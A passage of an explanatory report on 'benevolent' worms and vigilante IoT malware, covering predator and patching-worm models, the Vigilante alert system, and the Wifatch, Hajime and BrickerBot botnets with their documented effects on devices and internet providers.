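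A detector sensitive enough to react to 30 infections will also react to things that are not worms. The best systems that Weaver and Ellis knew of in 2006 raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. A false alarm is a nuisance if it only alerts a member of staff, but if it releases a ready-made worm, the defender attacks the internet about once a day for no reason, each time risking an outage like the Navy's. Having a person check each alarm first solves this problem but takes time. A five-minute check lets the malicious worm double six more times, which in the equal-speed model cuts the share of machines saved from 3% to about 0.05%.

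### Anti-worms, predators and nematodes

Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed saving time by turning a captured malicious worm into an anti-worm that disinfects the machines the original has infected. The anti-worm reuses part of the original's method of attack, so it targets the same machines and nobody has to write an exploit from scratch. They tested the method on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer and reported from simulations that it was effective, though with important limitations. They also measured its effect on the network. The method shortens the delay before release, but an anti-worm that spreads the same way as the original also tends to spread at the same speed, which is when the delay matters most.

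Another problem is that a benevolent worm that spreads to every vulnerable machine, infected or not, would flood the network with copies. Toyoizumi and Kara raised this in *Predators* (2002), a year before Welchia demonstrated it. They proposed a predator that looks for traces of a malicious program, enters the infected machine the same way the program did, removes the program and only then copies itself.

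They modelled this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. If *x* is the number of infected machines and *y* the number of predators, then

d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *axy*

d*y*/d*t* = *bxy*

Here *r* is the malicious program's growth rate, *a* is the rate at which a given predator finds and cleans a given infected machine, and *b* is *a* multiplied by the average number of copies a predator makes after each success. Infections start to fall once there are more than *r*/*a* predators. A small *b* lets the malicious program grow too large, and a large *b* causes an outbreak of predators, so they calculated the value that keeps the combined number of malicious programs and predators lowest. For Code Red they took *r* as 2 per hour and *a* as 1/100. The best predator would then make about one copy per success, and the combined number would never have exceeded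 about 2,000 worldwide, compared with the 359,000 machines Code Red actually infected.

The figure of 2,000 depends almost entirely on *a*. A value of 1/100 means that a predator finds any particular infected machine in about 100 hours. Each copy of Code Red found roughly two victims an hour among some 359,000 vulnerable machines, so it took about 180,000 hours to hit any particular one. The predator would therefore have to find a given machine about 1,800 times as fast as Code Red did. If it were only as fast as Code Red, the threshold *r*/*a* would be about 359,000 predators instead of 200, or about one for every vulnerable machine. Toyoizumi and Kara suggest that predators could listen for the packets that infected machines send out. This would help only a little, because a machine that scans at random contacts any particular predator just as rarely. The predator must also be able to enter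 the machine the way its prey did, which it can't do if the worm has closed the hole.

In his 2005 presentation *Nematodes*, named after the tiny worms that gardeners use against pests, Dave Aitel proposed that companies, governments and internet providers release controlled worms on their own networks to find and fix weak machines. Aitel, who founded the security company Immunity after working at the US National Security Agency, did not intend these worms to race malicious ones. He thought the savings would overcome what he called "unreasonable fear". His case rested on the state of large networks, which nobody has fully documented. A company that searches its network for vulnerable machines from a central scanner gets results that are out of date as soon as the scan ends, misses laptops that come and go, and needs another scanner for every section behind a firewall. If every machine scanned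 its neighbours, the search would cover the whole network.

Aitel proposed two ways to keep a nematode inside its owner's network. It would attack an address only if a server gave it permission, or it would carry a map of which networks it could attack from which others. Naraine (2005), in *Nematodes*, reported that Aitel demonstrated a research version at a conference in Kuala Lumpur. It could turn a prepared exploit into a small worm in under five minutes, but the worm only copied itself, and the controls were still a plan. Aitel admitted that worms are hard to write and log and use a lot of bandwidth, and that the algorithms needed to restrain them make them larger.

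When a network has one owner, legal permission is easier to get, and the owner can release the worm on a quiet weekend before any attack. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests that defences which patch machines without asking might find immediate use in networks owned by an enterprise or government agency. But Weaver and Ellis favoured ordinary patch management, because an owner who can set up a permission server can usually install update software too.

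### Spreading patches to machines that ask for them

Software that owners have agreed to run has a large advantage over a malicious worm because it does not need to scan. A worm in Weaver and Ellis's simulation wastes 14,300 scans for each machine it finds, while an update service already has a list of its subscribers and can keep a connection open to each one. The service can also start from many machines at once. In the equal-speed model, a patch that begins on 3,000 machines when the malicious worm has 30 would end up on 99% of the vulnerable machines.

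A central service can still be too slow if it has to send everyone the patch itself. *Using Predators to Combat Worms and Viruses* (2004) argues that adding servers cannot solve this because it would take an impractical number of them. Shakkottai and Srikant calculated how a fixed set of servers would fare against a worm like Code Red that would reach a large part of its 360,000 potential victims in about seven hours. Even when each server could hand out patches 300 times as fast as an infected machine could infect others, the worm still reached about 200,000 machines in that time, and cleaning them all took about 25 hours.

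They then let every patched machine pass the patch on to others. Spreading at only twice the worm's speed, the patch limited infections to a peak of around 1,000 machines and removed the worm in about five hours. Patches passed from peer to peer grow exponentially, as the worm does, while servers deliver a constant number of patches an hour and so are overtaken however fast they are. Throttling, which limits how quickly any machine can open new connections, slows the worm and increases the patch's lead over it.

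Shakkottai and Srikant point out that the same equations would describe a patching worm. Unlike a worm's targets, the machines in their model have agreed to the update by subscribing to a patch provider. Their results also assume that infected machines keep accepting patches, which a worm could prevent by disabling the update software. The model assumes the patch is ready while few machines are infected, which was reasonable for worms such as Blaster, whose patch was already weeks old when the worm appeared. *On the race of worms, alerts, and patches* (2008) studied a system with a patch server in each section of the network, and concluded that even "dumb" worms that scan at random require very fast patching.

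Research of this kind caused a public row in February 2008. Vojnović, Gupta and colleagues (2008), in *Sampling Strategies for Epidemic-Style Information Dissemination*, had studied how to spread data between machines that are unevenly distributed over the internet, reaching a given fraction of them with as few contacts as possible. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft Research, and a press article described the idea as making software updates behave more like worms. Bruce Schneier, in *Benevolent Worms*, called this "a stupid idea" and reprinted his earlier criticism of worms that patch machines without consent. Espiner, in *Microsoft slammed for 'stupid' friendly-worm idea*, compared the idea to Welchia.

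Several of Schneier's readers told him that he had misread the paper. They wrote that it was about efficient distribution and mentioned worms as one of many applications. Microsoft denied that it was building such a worm, and Vojnović and colleagues put a notice at the front of the technical report saying that the work was basic research and that they had no plans to put it into products. The confusion is understandable, since the mathematics of contacting machines at random is the same whether or not their owners have agreed to it. In *Microsoft moves to squash friendly worm*, Dark Reading still wondered what else the work could be for. The article also quoted Chuanyi Ji of Georgia Tech, who, according to the copy in Information Security News, was interested in designing a "perfect worm" that could deliver patches faster than an attacking worm could spread.

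### Alerts that prove themselves

A patching worm cannot outrun a malicious one if the patch has not been written yet. Costa and colleagues designed Vigilante for worms that exploit a hole the software's maker does not know about. Some participating machines act as detectors. A machine that does not need a database, for example, can run a closely monitored database server as a decoy. When a worm attacks the decoy, the detector records the messages that carried out the attack and sends them to the other machines as an alert.

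A machine that receives an alert doesn't have to trust the sender. It replays the recorded messages against its own version of the software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. If the attack works there, the warning is genuine. Costa and colleagues call alerts that can be checked this way self-certifying alerts. The machine then analyses how the attack succeeded and builds a filter that discards any message that would take the program down the same path. False alarms make an automatic patching worm dangerous, but they have little effect here because machines don't act on alerts that fail the test. The filter also leaves the program itself unchanged, so there is no forced restart and no patch that could break something else.

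In simulations, Costa and colleagues' Vigilante system was fast enough to keep up with real worms. Its Windows prototype verified an alert in 10 to 75 milliseconds and built a filter in at most about 3.4 seconds, and the filters added no more than about 2% to the processor's work. The researchers simulated 500,000 machines, with one detector for every thousand vulnerable ones. Once a worm touched a detector, the alert reached almost every vulnerable machine in about 2.5 seconds. Slammer, Code Red and Blaster each infected less than 5% of the vulnerable machines, even when infected machines tried to clog the system with fake alerts. Vigilante was less effective against a worm eight times as fast as Slammer, or when 10,000 machines were infected at the start.

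*Phagocytes* (Chen, Lua and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar job to a minority of well-connected machines in a file-sharing network. Later proposals for neighbour-scanning AI agents resemble this arrangement. Each of these machines monitors a group of ordinary members, cuts off any that behave as if infected, and hands out patches signed by the system's maintainer. It passes on a warning from its peers only after enough of them have raised it, so a single compromised machine can't set off a general alarm.

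Under these assumptions, Vigilante does far better than a patching worm released at the same moment, but its software must be on every machine it protects before the malicious worm arrives. A router whose owner never installs updates would not be running it, nor would a cheap camera with a factory password. In the 2010s, botnets of such devices attracted people willing to break into them without permission.

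## Did Wifatch and Hajime make the devices they took over safer?

Wifatch and Hajime probably made devices safer, but in most cases only until the next restart. Linux.Wifatch, discovered in 2014, and Hajime, discovered in 2016, were vigilante botnets, whose operators claimed to protect devices they had no legal authority to enter. Both got into home routers, cameras and video recorders, then closed the login service they had used to enter. Researchers who monitored them did not see them launch attacks. However, neither botnet changed the password it had used, and both let their authors run any program on the devices.

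### Why cameras and routers attracted vigilantes

Cheap connected devices are easy to take over and hard to repair. Many models ship with the same user name and password and accept logins over Telnet, an old protocol for sending typed commands to a remote machine. They run day and night without antivirus software, and their owners rarely check the settings. *Uncleanable and Unkillable*, a paper by Hilt, McArdle and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, adds that a router often belongs to the internet provider, so even a worried customer may be unable to log in as administrator and update it.

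In 2016 a worm called Mirai exploited this weakness by logging in to devices with a list of default passwords. It had taken over nearly 65,000 devices after 20 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. It peaked at about 600,000 that November. Its operators flooded the news site KrebsOnSecurity with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, and then hit Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites, with 1.2 terabits a second. Mirai's source code became public on 30 September, and *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things* (Griffioen and Doerr, 2020) traces dozens of later botnets largely to its publication.

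### Wifatch and its authors' answers

Wifatch was active two years before Mirai. SecurityWeek (2015) reported that a researcher noticed unfamiliar processes on his home router in November 2014. Hilt and colleagues link the idea behind Wifatch to Carna, a 2012 botnet whose author had used some 420,000 devices to survey the internet. Symantec (2015) monitored Wifatch for several months and estimated that the worm was on tens of thousands of devices, most of which it had entered over Telnet by guessing weak passwords. Each device joined and received updates through a peer-to-peer network, in which members pass files to one another without a central server.

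Once inside, Wifatch stopped the device's Telnet service. Anyone who then tried to log in that way got a message asking the owner to change the password and update the firmware. Wifatch also looked for well-known malware and removed it. It set Dahua video recorders to restart every week. Symantec guessed that Wifatch could not defend these recorders properly, and that a weekly restart would at least clear out whatever was running on them. If so, the restart would also have removed Wifatch until the recorder was infected again.

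The message was sensible, but few owners would have seen it, because it appeared only when someone tried to log in over Telnet. People who had never changed a factory password were unlikely to do that.

Symantec found no code for launching attacks in Wifatch, and the author had not tried to hide how it worked. Symantec did find several general-purpose backdoors, but Wifatch checked a cryptographic signature before obeying any command sent through them, which made it harder for an outsider to take over the network.

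On 5 October 2015 Wifatch's authors released its code and published a list of questions and answers in reply to Symantec. They gave their reasons as learning, understanding, fun and, fourth, security. They agreed with the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman that ethical software should have a free licence and ask before acting, and conceded that they had managed only half of this. They felt bad about using other people's devices, but thought that removing criminal software should save enough bandwidth and electricity, and prevent enough password theft, to outweigh that use. That is plausible for a router that was already mining bitcoin for a thief, but much less so for one that Wifatch reached before any criminal did.

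Wifatch's developers said owners could trust them not to do harm, but that this was no help because "somebody could steal the key, no matter how well I protect it". They thought it more likely that a bug in their code would let anybody in. They also said Wifatch used a few obvious passwords that any stranger could have tried, and so entered only devices with no protection at all.

### How Hajime took its orders

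Edwards and Profetis (2016) described Hajime on 16 October, about two weeks after the release of Mirai's code. Like Mirai, Hajime logged in over Telnet with default passwords. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) reported that it tried the same username and password combinations as Mirai, plus two more. Its discoverers named it Hajime, Japanese for "beginning", to go with Mirai, which means "future".

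Mirai's devices received commands from a server, which the authorities could find and shut down. Hajime had no such server. Its devices joined the public network that BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, uses to connect its users. At midnight each day, every device searched that network for a small settings file that listed the current versions of Hajime's two programs, one for communicating and one for spreading. The search term was a hash, a fixed-length code that each device computed from the file's name and the date, so all the devices computed the same new term without contacting the operator. The search returned the addresses of other infected devices that held the file. After reading the file, the device fetched any version newer than its own.

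Anyone can join the BitTorrent network and offer a forged file, so Hajime's author signed the real ones. 360 Netlab's *Is Hajime botnet dead?* (2017) explains that every copy of the worm contained a public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. Only the holder of the matching private key could sign files, and devices rejected any file whose signature did not match. This protected the botnet well against rivals, but it also meant that anyone with the private key could control every device.

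About every ten minutes, Hajime displayed a notice on the device's terminal that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems" and said that contact was closed. A white hat is a hacker who uses the skill for defence. Few owners of a security camera ever open its terminal, so researchers saw the notice more than anyone else. It was signed "Hajime Author", a name that had appeared nowhere in the worm and that its author must have taken from the researchers' report. The author had evidently read the report closely, since later versions fixed every bug it mentioned and no longer matched its detection signatures.

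Symantec found no attack code in Hajime beyond what the worm needed to spread. However, Hajime took more steps than Wifatch to hide its files and processes, and its author could open a command line on any infected device at any time.

### What the four closed ports protected

As soon as Hajime took over a device, it blocked four ports, the numbered channels on which a device listens for particular kinds of connection. Ports 23 and 5358 carry Telnet logins. Port 7547, and on some devices port 5555, lets internet providers manage customers' modems remotely. Kaspersky's *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet* describes a flaw in this management service that Hajime itself had begun to exploit. Mirai attacked some of the same ports, so blocking them made the device safer from Mirai. The block may also have kept out the internet provider, whose remote management was one of the few ways the device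 could have received proper repairs.

Symantec explained that this protection did not last because Hajime kept its changes in working memory, which a device loses when it restarts. The device then came back with its factory password and with Telnet open. Whichever worm found it first could infect it, perhaps Mirai one day and Hajime after the next restart. A permanent repair would have required new firmware, which differs between models and sometimes has to be installed by someone with physical access to the device. Vigilante malware could instead break the device, as BrickerBot was doing by April 2017.

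The main study of Hajime, *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019), found that half of all infections lasted less than about five hours. Something other than device restarts was probably ending some of them, though the researchers could not determine what. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and about once a month in developed ones, yet Hajime's infections were generally shorter in the United States than in India or Brazil.

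It is also unclear whether Hajime's author ever found a way for it to survive a restart. Herwig and colleagues report that an update on 26 March 2018, for the most common type of processor in the botnet, let Hajime start again by itself after a restart. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues write in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) that Hajime cannot do this and has to infect a restarted device again. Both could be right if the author tested the feature and then withdrew it.

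Hajime is harder to justify than Wifatch because it did not rely only on default passwords. By May 2018 it could exploit about ten weaknesses. One exploit, for MikroTik routers, came from a leak of CIA hacking tools, and another used flaws in fibre-optic routers that researchers had published only ten days earlier. Hajime could therefore infect a router even if its owner had chosen a strong password. Both exploits entered through the router's web interface, which does not use any of the four ports that Herwig and colleagues list as blocked. Unless later versions blocked more than those four, a criminal could have used the same exploits to get in after Hajime. Böck and colleagues write that Hajime closes vulnerable ports, but they don't specify which. Yet when they looked up two days' worth of Hajime's addresses in Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, it had information on services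 at 51% of them, compared with 14% for Mozi, a criminal botnet of similar size. They attribute the difference to Mozi's ability to survive restarts, which gives outside scanners no chance to see an open port.

### Thousands of devices, or hundreds of thousands?

In April 2017 Symantec estimated that Hajime had tens of thousands of devices. Nine days later Computerworld's *Next-gen IoT botnet Hajime nearly 300K strong* (2017) reported Kaspersky's figure of 297,499, not far below the roughly 400,000 then quoted for Mirai.

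Kaspersky had counted infected devices in three ways, with very different results. A honeypot with Telnet open recorded successful attacks from 2,540 addresses in a day, but this covered only the devices that happened to find that one computer. Kaspersky then searched the BitTorrent network for devices offering Hajime's settings file and found 15,888 addresses, but the network reveals only some of the devices holding a file. Finally, Kaspersky posed as a source of the file and recorded every address that requested it, which produced the 297,499 figure. It considered this the best method because nearly every infected device had to request the file.

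The third method catches nearly every device but counts many of them more than once. Internet providers often give a household a new address, sometimes every day, so a router that asks for the file from five addresses during the research period is counted as five routers. Some providers also put many customers behind one shared address, which makes the count too low. In China, Herwig and colleagues found more than three infected devices for every address they saw.

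The researchers avoided both errors by counting keys instead of addresses. Before two Hajime devices exchange a file, each sends the other a public key for encrypting the connection. Each device creates its own key, separate from the author's signing key, whenever Hajime's communication program starts. From 26 January to 31 May 2018, the researchers searched the BitTorrent network every 16 minutes for devices offering Hajime's files. They also pretended to offer the files themselves, to attract devices looking for them. They then connected to each device they found, recorded its key and disconnected.

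Researchers tracking Hajime for four months saw 5.4 million addresses and 10.5 million keys. But during the first two months, about 40,000 devices were running Hajime at any one time. Every twenty minutes, about 2,000 keys disappeared and another 2,000 appeared, enough to replace a botnet of that size in about seven hours. Many of the new keys must have come from devices that had run Hajime before, since a device gets a new key when it restarts.

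The botnet grew suddenly when its author added new exploits. After the MikroTik update on 24 March 2018, it went from about 43,000 to 93,000 devices in a little over a day, and the share that a scanning service could recognise as MikroTik routers rose from 0.79% to 80.29% overnight. The May exploit for fibre-optic routers produced the highest count, 95,746, within 31 hours, but the number had fallen to about 42,000 by the end of that month. So Symantec's estimate was of the right order of magnitude for the devices Hajime controlled at one time, while Kaspersky's figure is closer to a count of all the addresses they had used over a longer period.

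### Did Hajime take devices from Mirai?

Mirai shrank from about 600,000 devices at the end of November 2016 to about 100,000 at the end of February 2017, while Hajime was spreading through the same kinds of device with nearly the same passwords. Hajime probably never held more than a small fraction of 500,000 devices at once, so it could have displaced Mirai from only a minority of the devices Mirai lost. The number of infected devices at one Vietnamese internet provider fell by 90% over roughly the same months, which looks more like a clean-up or a change in the provider's network than the work of a worm that scans the whole internet at random. Rival versions of Mirai were also taking devices from one another.

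In the equal-speed model of two competing worms, restarts leave each worm's share of devices unchanged on average. Suppose that 40,000 devices run Hajime and 200,000 run Mirai, and that all of them scan at the same rate with the same list of passwords. A device that restarts has one chance in six of going to Hajime and five in six of going to Mirai, which are the shares the worms already have. To push Mirai back, Hajime would have needed to scan faster, hold devices for longer or get in by routes that Mirai lacked. It did gain new routes, but the devices it could reach only by those routes were ones that Mirai could not have entered with a password.

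Herwig and colleagues compared the sizes of the two botnets but did not test whether one grew at the other's expense. Böck and colleagues came closest to a direct test by tracking Hajime and Mozi together from July 2022 to February 2023. If devices passed from one worm to another at each restart, as Symantec had described, many addresses should have moved between the botnets. The researchers found only 611 possible takeovers, and they think even that is probably too high. They attribute the low number to the botnets using different exploits and so infecting different devices. If they are right, Hajime was not protecting its devices from Mozi, because Mozi would mostly not have reached them. Early versions of Mirai were probably different, because they competed with Hajime for the same devices.

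Herwig and colleagues compared Hajime's and Mirai's attempts to exploit one flaw in the remote management of home routers. When either worm tried the exploit on a device that was not vulnerable, the device sometimes mistook the worm's command for the name of a time server and asked the internet's directory system to look it up. Because the name was invalid, the request went to one of the thirteen root servers at the top of that system. The researchers had access to a fifth of the traffic at one root server, where they counted about 125 million such requests between November 2016 and April 2018. They attributed 96.6% of these to Hajime, which claimed to be protecting devices, and 3.3% to Mirai. Mirai also spread in other ways, so the figures don't show that Hajime scanned more overall.

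Hajime may have prevented some harm in 2017, but it did not stop Mirai's descendants from multiplying. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) reports that the number of servers controlling botnets rose 24% in the second half of 2025, and attributes the increase mainly to new versions of Mirai.

### Who held the key?

Hajime protected a device for hours at a time, but the worm's author could send the device orders whenever the worm was on it. Herwig and colleagues observed 50 updates to the settings file sent through the botnet between March and May 2018. New versions of the communication program reached almost every device within a day, because all the devices checked for updates at midnight. An attack program would have spread just as quickly. The researchers concluded that Hajime could carry out a large and closely coordinated attack, although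 they had not seen it attack anyone.

Nobody has publicly identified Hajime's author. Herwig and colleagues suspected that it was run from the Netherlands, because it avoided scanning three blocks of addresses linked to the same Dutch hosting company and because the first use of a new exploit came from a Dutch address. On 2 April 2018 the author replaced the usual notice with Archimedes' boast about moving the world with a lever.

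Outsiders could not be sure that the same person still controlled Hajime. On 29 August 2017, 360 Netlab captured a settings file that had a valid signature but lacked the white-hat notice and listed programs for ordinary PCs, which Hajime had never infected. Either the author meant to expand to PCs, or someone had obtained the private key and was sending out files. Netlab thought the first explanation more likely, and no attack followed. Still, Netlab was one of the few teams that had worked out how to take part in Hajime's network, and if it could not rule out that a thief was in control, ordinary device owners had no way of knowing.

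Hajime's author controlled tens of thousands of devices for years, and there is no report of an attack using them. Hilt and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Hajime had never made money. They declined to classify it as criminal and no longer considered it dangerous. But this record depended on the restraint and care of one unknown person, and Hajime gave the devices' owners little protection.

Hajime's author seems to have abandoned it in 2018, the year of the last update that Böck and colleagues know of. 360 Netlab's *P2P Botnets* ranked it second in size among five peer-to-peer botnets in November 2022, with more infections in Iran than anywhere else. Böck and colleagues tracked it for eight months from July 2022 and counted an average of about 14,300 devices a day, with the total falling by only about a dozen a day. Unlike Welchia, whose author gave it an expiry date, Hajime was still breaking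 into devices more than four years after its last known update.

Even someone with the private key might not be able to end it now. In late 2023 an unknown party sent Mozi's devices a program that replaced the worm, and many people thought Mozi was finished. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for it in 2025 and found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, still scanning for others and spreading the worm.

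## What happened when BrickerBot destroyed insecure devices?

Hajime's protection disappeared whenever a device restarted. BrickerBot, which became known in 2017, permanently disabled the same kinds of insecure routers and cameras by damaging them. Its author, who called himself Janit0r, said he had disabled more than ten million devices in 13 months. Researchers confirmed that the attack could destroy a device, but the total is only his claim. Most of the known harm was to internet providers and their customers.

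### How it broke a device

The security company Radware ran a honeypot that BrickerBot attacked 1,895 times over four days in March 2017. According to Radware's *"BrickerBot" Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017), BrickerBot got in over Telnet with factory passwords, as Mirai did. It then used ordinary system commands to overwrite the device's storage, delete its files and remove the setting that directed its internet traffic. The commands also limited the device to one task at a time, where such devices normally allow tens of thousands.

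A second version began attacking the honeypot within an hour of the first. It made only 333 attempts, but it targeted more kinds of storage and blocked all outgoing traffic. Its attacks came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

Radware ran the first version's commands on a type of camera that Mirai could infect. In *BrickerBot* (2017), a follow-up later that April, the company reported that the camera dropped off the network and did not respond after a restart. The factory reset button did not revive it either, presumably because the commands had overwritten the software that a reset needs.

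ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, published a warning on 12 April. In the updated version, *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), the team told owners to change default passwords and switch off Telnet. It added that factories and utilities often have internet-connected equipment installed without the owner's knowledge. The team had no information on how many machines were carrying out the attacks.

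### Why it was not a worm

BrickerBot did not spread from victim to victim, because a device it had wiped could not attack anything. SiliconANGLE's *Nasty new bot bricks devices in 'permanent denial-of-service' attack* (2017) gave this as the main difference from Mirai. Janit0r instead attacked from separate machines he already controlled.

This gave him more control than the author of a worm has. The damage grew only as fast as he added attacking machines, and he could choose a region, pause to change the method, or stop. He described test runs against providers in the Asia-Pacific region in late July and a large campaign in Latin America starting on 9 August. Welchia needed an expiry date to end, and Hajime was still spreading years after its last known update, but BrickerBot's attacks would end when he stopped running them. However, he could not restore a device he had wiped, so a stop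 command like the one that ended the Xerox worm would have spared only the devices he had not yet reached.

He also could not tell what many of the devices were for. In March 2017 he attacked two families of hacked cameras. He later noticed that some of their login names "strongly implied airports and other important facilities", as he wrote in *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), his pseudonymous farewell message. After Radware published its findings, he concluded that he needed better ways to recognise risky targets.

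The attacking machines belonged to other people too. Radware counted 15 of them in the first 12 hours of a third version, which made 1,118 attempts on one honeypot. Janit0r claimed to control hundreds of thousands of routers belonging to internet providers. He said he had taken them over with a separate program that could start from one breached router and work through the rest of a provider's network with varying degrees of automation. If that is true, the vigilante botnet behind BrickerBot grew somewhat like a worm, although BrickerBot did not copy itself. He refused to publish the separate program because he considered it too dangerous.

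### Janit0r's argument

In April 2017, Janit0r told the news site Bleeping Computer that he had expected the huge attacks of 2016 to force the industry to secure its products, but months later they had not. He argued that each camera he disabled protected other people from attack, because a dead camera cannot join a botnet, and that its owner would complain to whoever sold it. Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims* quotes his hope that dangerous devices would become "the merchant's and manufacturer's problem rather than our problem". He compared the devices to cars and power tools. In a passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *This Hacker Is My New Hero*, he argued that a shop would immediately stop selling a car whose safety feature failed nine times out of ten.

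BrickerBot's creator called the project "Internet Chemotherapy", after a harsh treatment given only to sick patients. He meant it to give governments and manufacturers another year to deal with insecure devices.

The first part of the argument is sound, since a wiped device is harmless to others. The second part depends on the owner knowing why the device died, still having a warranty, and buying something better next time. None of the commands that Radware described left the owner a message. An owner who assumes the camera simply broke might replace it with the same model, and F5's *BrickerBot Do Good Intentions Justify the Means or Deliver Meaningful Results* argues that the effort is useless if the replacement is just as insecure.

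Janit0r also said that destruction was "plan B", which BrickerBot used only when it failed to secure a device without damage. He did not explain how it tried to secure devices. Radware's recordings show the third version of BrickerBot starting to overwrite storage immediately, though a honeypot may not have looked like a device that the program could secure. Janit0r said he had been cleaning up providers' networks without damage since 2015, and had turned to sabotage after the discovery of a flaw that let anyone on the internet send commands to certain home routers.

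### Ten million devices?

Janit0r said he had disabled about 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than two million by late April, according to Silicon UK, and more than ten million by the time he retired on 10 December. The last two figures imply an average of about 35,000 devices a day for seven and a half months. Disabling a device did not always mean destroying it. He said that his first attack, on Deutsche Telekom's customers in November 2016, only deleted the route their routers used to reach the internet, which F5 describes as a temporary change.

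No outside count supports the total. Radware wrote that it could not assess how far the attacks had spread, and a destroyed camera looks the same to a scanner as an unplugged one. Justin Shattuck of the security company F5 wanted to believe the claim because it would explain a lull in attacks that his team recorded in 2017. But he had no data on which devices BrickerBot had disabled, and Hajime could equally have caused the lull.

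If Janit0r's claim of ten million destroyed devices is right, BrickerBot removed a large part of the devices available to botnets, since ten million is about 17 times the number Mirai held at its peak. Shattuck called ten million barely a blip beside the 8.4 billion connected devices that the research firm Gartner expected in 2017, but most of those were never open to a botnet.

### Sierra Tel

Sierra Tel, a small internet provider in the Californian foothills, learned on Monday 10 April 2017 that thousands of its customers had lost their connections. Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* reported that all of them used the same model of Zyxel modem, and that the attack had reset the modems to factory settings, so they could no longer log in to the network. Customers lined up at the company's two offices. Staff gave out all 1,500 spare modems and tried to order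 2,000 more, but the manufacturer could offer only 100 for the following week because other providers were ordering replacements too.

The company saved many of the old modems by blocking the vulnerability and installing fresh software. These customers ended up safer than before because technicians had physical access to the modems. The work took nearly two weeks, according to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*, and some customers also lost telephone service.

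Janit0r told Bleeping Computer that BrickerBot had been active on the network at the time, but that other malware, which he suspected was Mirai, had just infected the same modems and might have caused some of the trouble. No outsider has separated the effects of the two, so BrickerBot's share of the outage is uncertain. Janit0r praised the company for admitting the attack to its customers and called the criticism it received for doing so depressing.

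### India

In late July 2017, modems stopped working at two state-run Indian providers, BSNL and MTNL. Estimates of how many varied widely. BSNL's chairman put the number at nearly 2,000 in Firstpost's *Following malware attack, BSNL asks users to change the default passwords* (2017), and a later company statement in Deccan Herald's *Virus attack modems contained BSNL* mentioned a few thousand subscribers. But a report in The Hindu, reposted by brambedkar59 as *Malware affects 60,000 BSNL broadband modems in Karnataka*, counted at least 60,000 in Karnataka alone. Officials in Hyderabad, in another state, believed about 45% of broadband connections were down, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malware attacks BSNL broadband services nationwide*. Janit0r claimed a few hundred thousand across both companies.

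BSNL had a reason to give a low number and Janit0r a high one. The Karnataka figure is the most specific. Bose's *Was It "BrickerBot"?* reports roughly 10,000 affected MTNL customers in Delhi, and the two figures together suggest a total of at least 70,000.

Most of the modems recovered after a reset, but someone then had to re-enter the connection settings, which many customers found hard to do over the telephone. Other customers needed new modems. Some modems were reinfected as soon as they were back online. In Hyderabad, BSNL had just promoted many of its mechanics, who stopped handling complaints, so the company asked customers to bring their modems to a service centre, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Vulnerable modems need security cover*.

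The attribution to BrickerBot is based on Janit0r's own statement. Bose notes that infected modems were also sending people to advertising and pornographic sites. Criminals do this to make money, and it does not help disable a modem. Several programs had probably infected the same modems at once, as happened at Sierra Tel.

Janit0r said he claimed responsibility because relations between India and China were tense and he feared India would blame China. Bose, writing for an Indian military think tank, still listed a hostile state testing India's defences as a possible explanation. When an anonymous attack cuts off tens of thousands of people, its purpose is hard to judge from its effects.

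### Who paid, and did anyone change?

Households lost their internet connections, for three days in Hyderabad, and providers paid for technicians, helplines and spare modems. The manufacturers don't appear to have paid in either case. Zyxel's immediate problem was a shortage of replacement modems.

The providers did make some changes. Sierra Tel closed the hole in the modems it repaired, and Indian users noticed that BSNL and MTNL had begun blocking Telnet and another kind of remote login across the country. In his farewell message that December, Janit0r wrote that simple network restrictions of this kind would have solved 99% of the problem cases. BSNL announced that it was spending 1 billion rupees, about $16 million, on network security, but it had probably planned this before the attack. Indian Infrastructure's *Networks of state-run operators witness malware attacks* (2017) reported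 on 12 August, less than three weeks after the attack, that BSNL had already finished the first half of the programme.

The best evidence of BrickerBot's effect on manufacturers is Janit0r's account of September 2017. He says he disabled more than a million video recorders and cameras that month, mostly from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua. Both companies published statements that mentioned or alluded to attacks, and he says owners then updated a huge number of devices. If his account is right, he achieved a real gain by frightening owners into installing patches, but the makers had already released those patches months earlier. *Internet Chemotherapy* ultimately recommends slower remedies, such as security laws and refusing to buy products without guaranteed updates.

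*AntibIoTic* (2017), which proposed a white worm that would secure devices and notify their owners, compared BrickerBot with Hajime, Wifatch and similar programs. BrickerBot was the only one that secured devices permanently, but the researchers strongly disapproved of its method and refused to count it.

### Did the attacks fall?

Janit0r pointed to falling attack figures from Akamai, a company that carries and protects much of the web's traffic. Some of these figures support him. Grigore (2017) reported in *State of the Internet Security 2017*, a presentation for Akamai, that the number of addresses taking part in flooding attacks fell 98%, from 595,000 in the first quarter of 2017 to 11,000 in the second. The largest attack that quarter was 75 gigabits a second, compared with 623 in the third quarter of 2016. Akamai wrote in *The State of the Internet / Security / Q2 2017* (2017) that hundreds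 of thousands of attacking machines "were taken offline", but did not identify who or what had done it.

But Janit0r also wrote that the total number of attacks had fallen by 28% that quarter, whereas Akamai had reported a 28% rise. Attackers had found other machines, and the strongest attacks of the quarter came from PBot, a botnet with only hundreds of machines. Grigore called flooding attacks cyclical, so part of the fall might have happened anyway.

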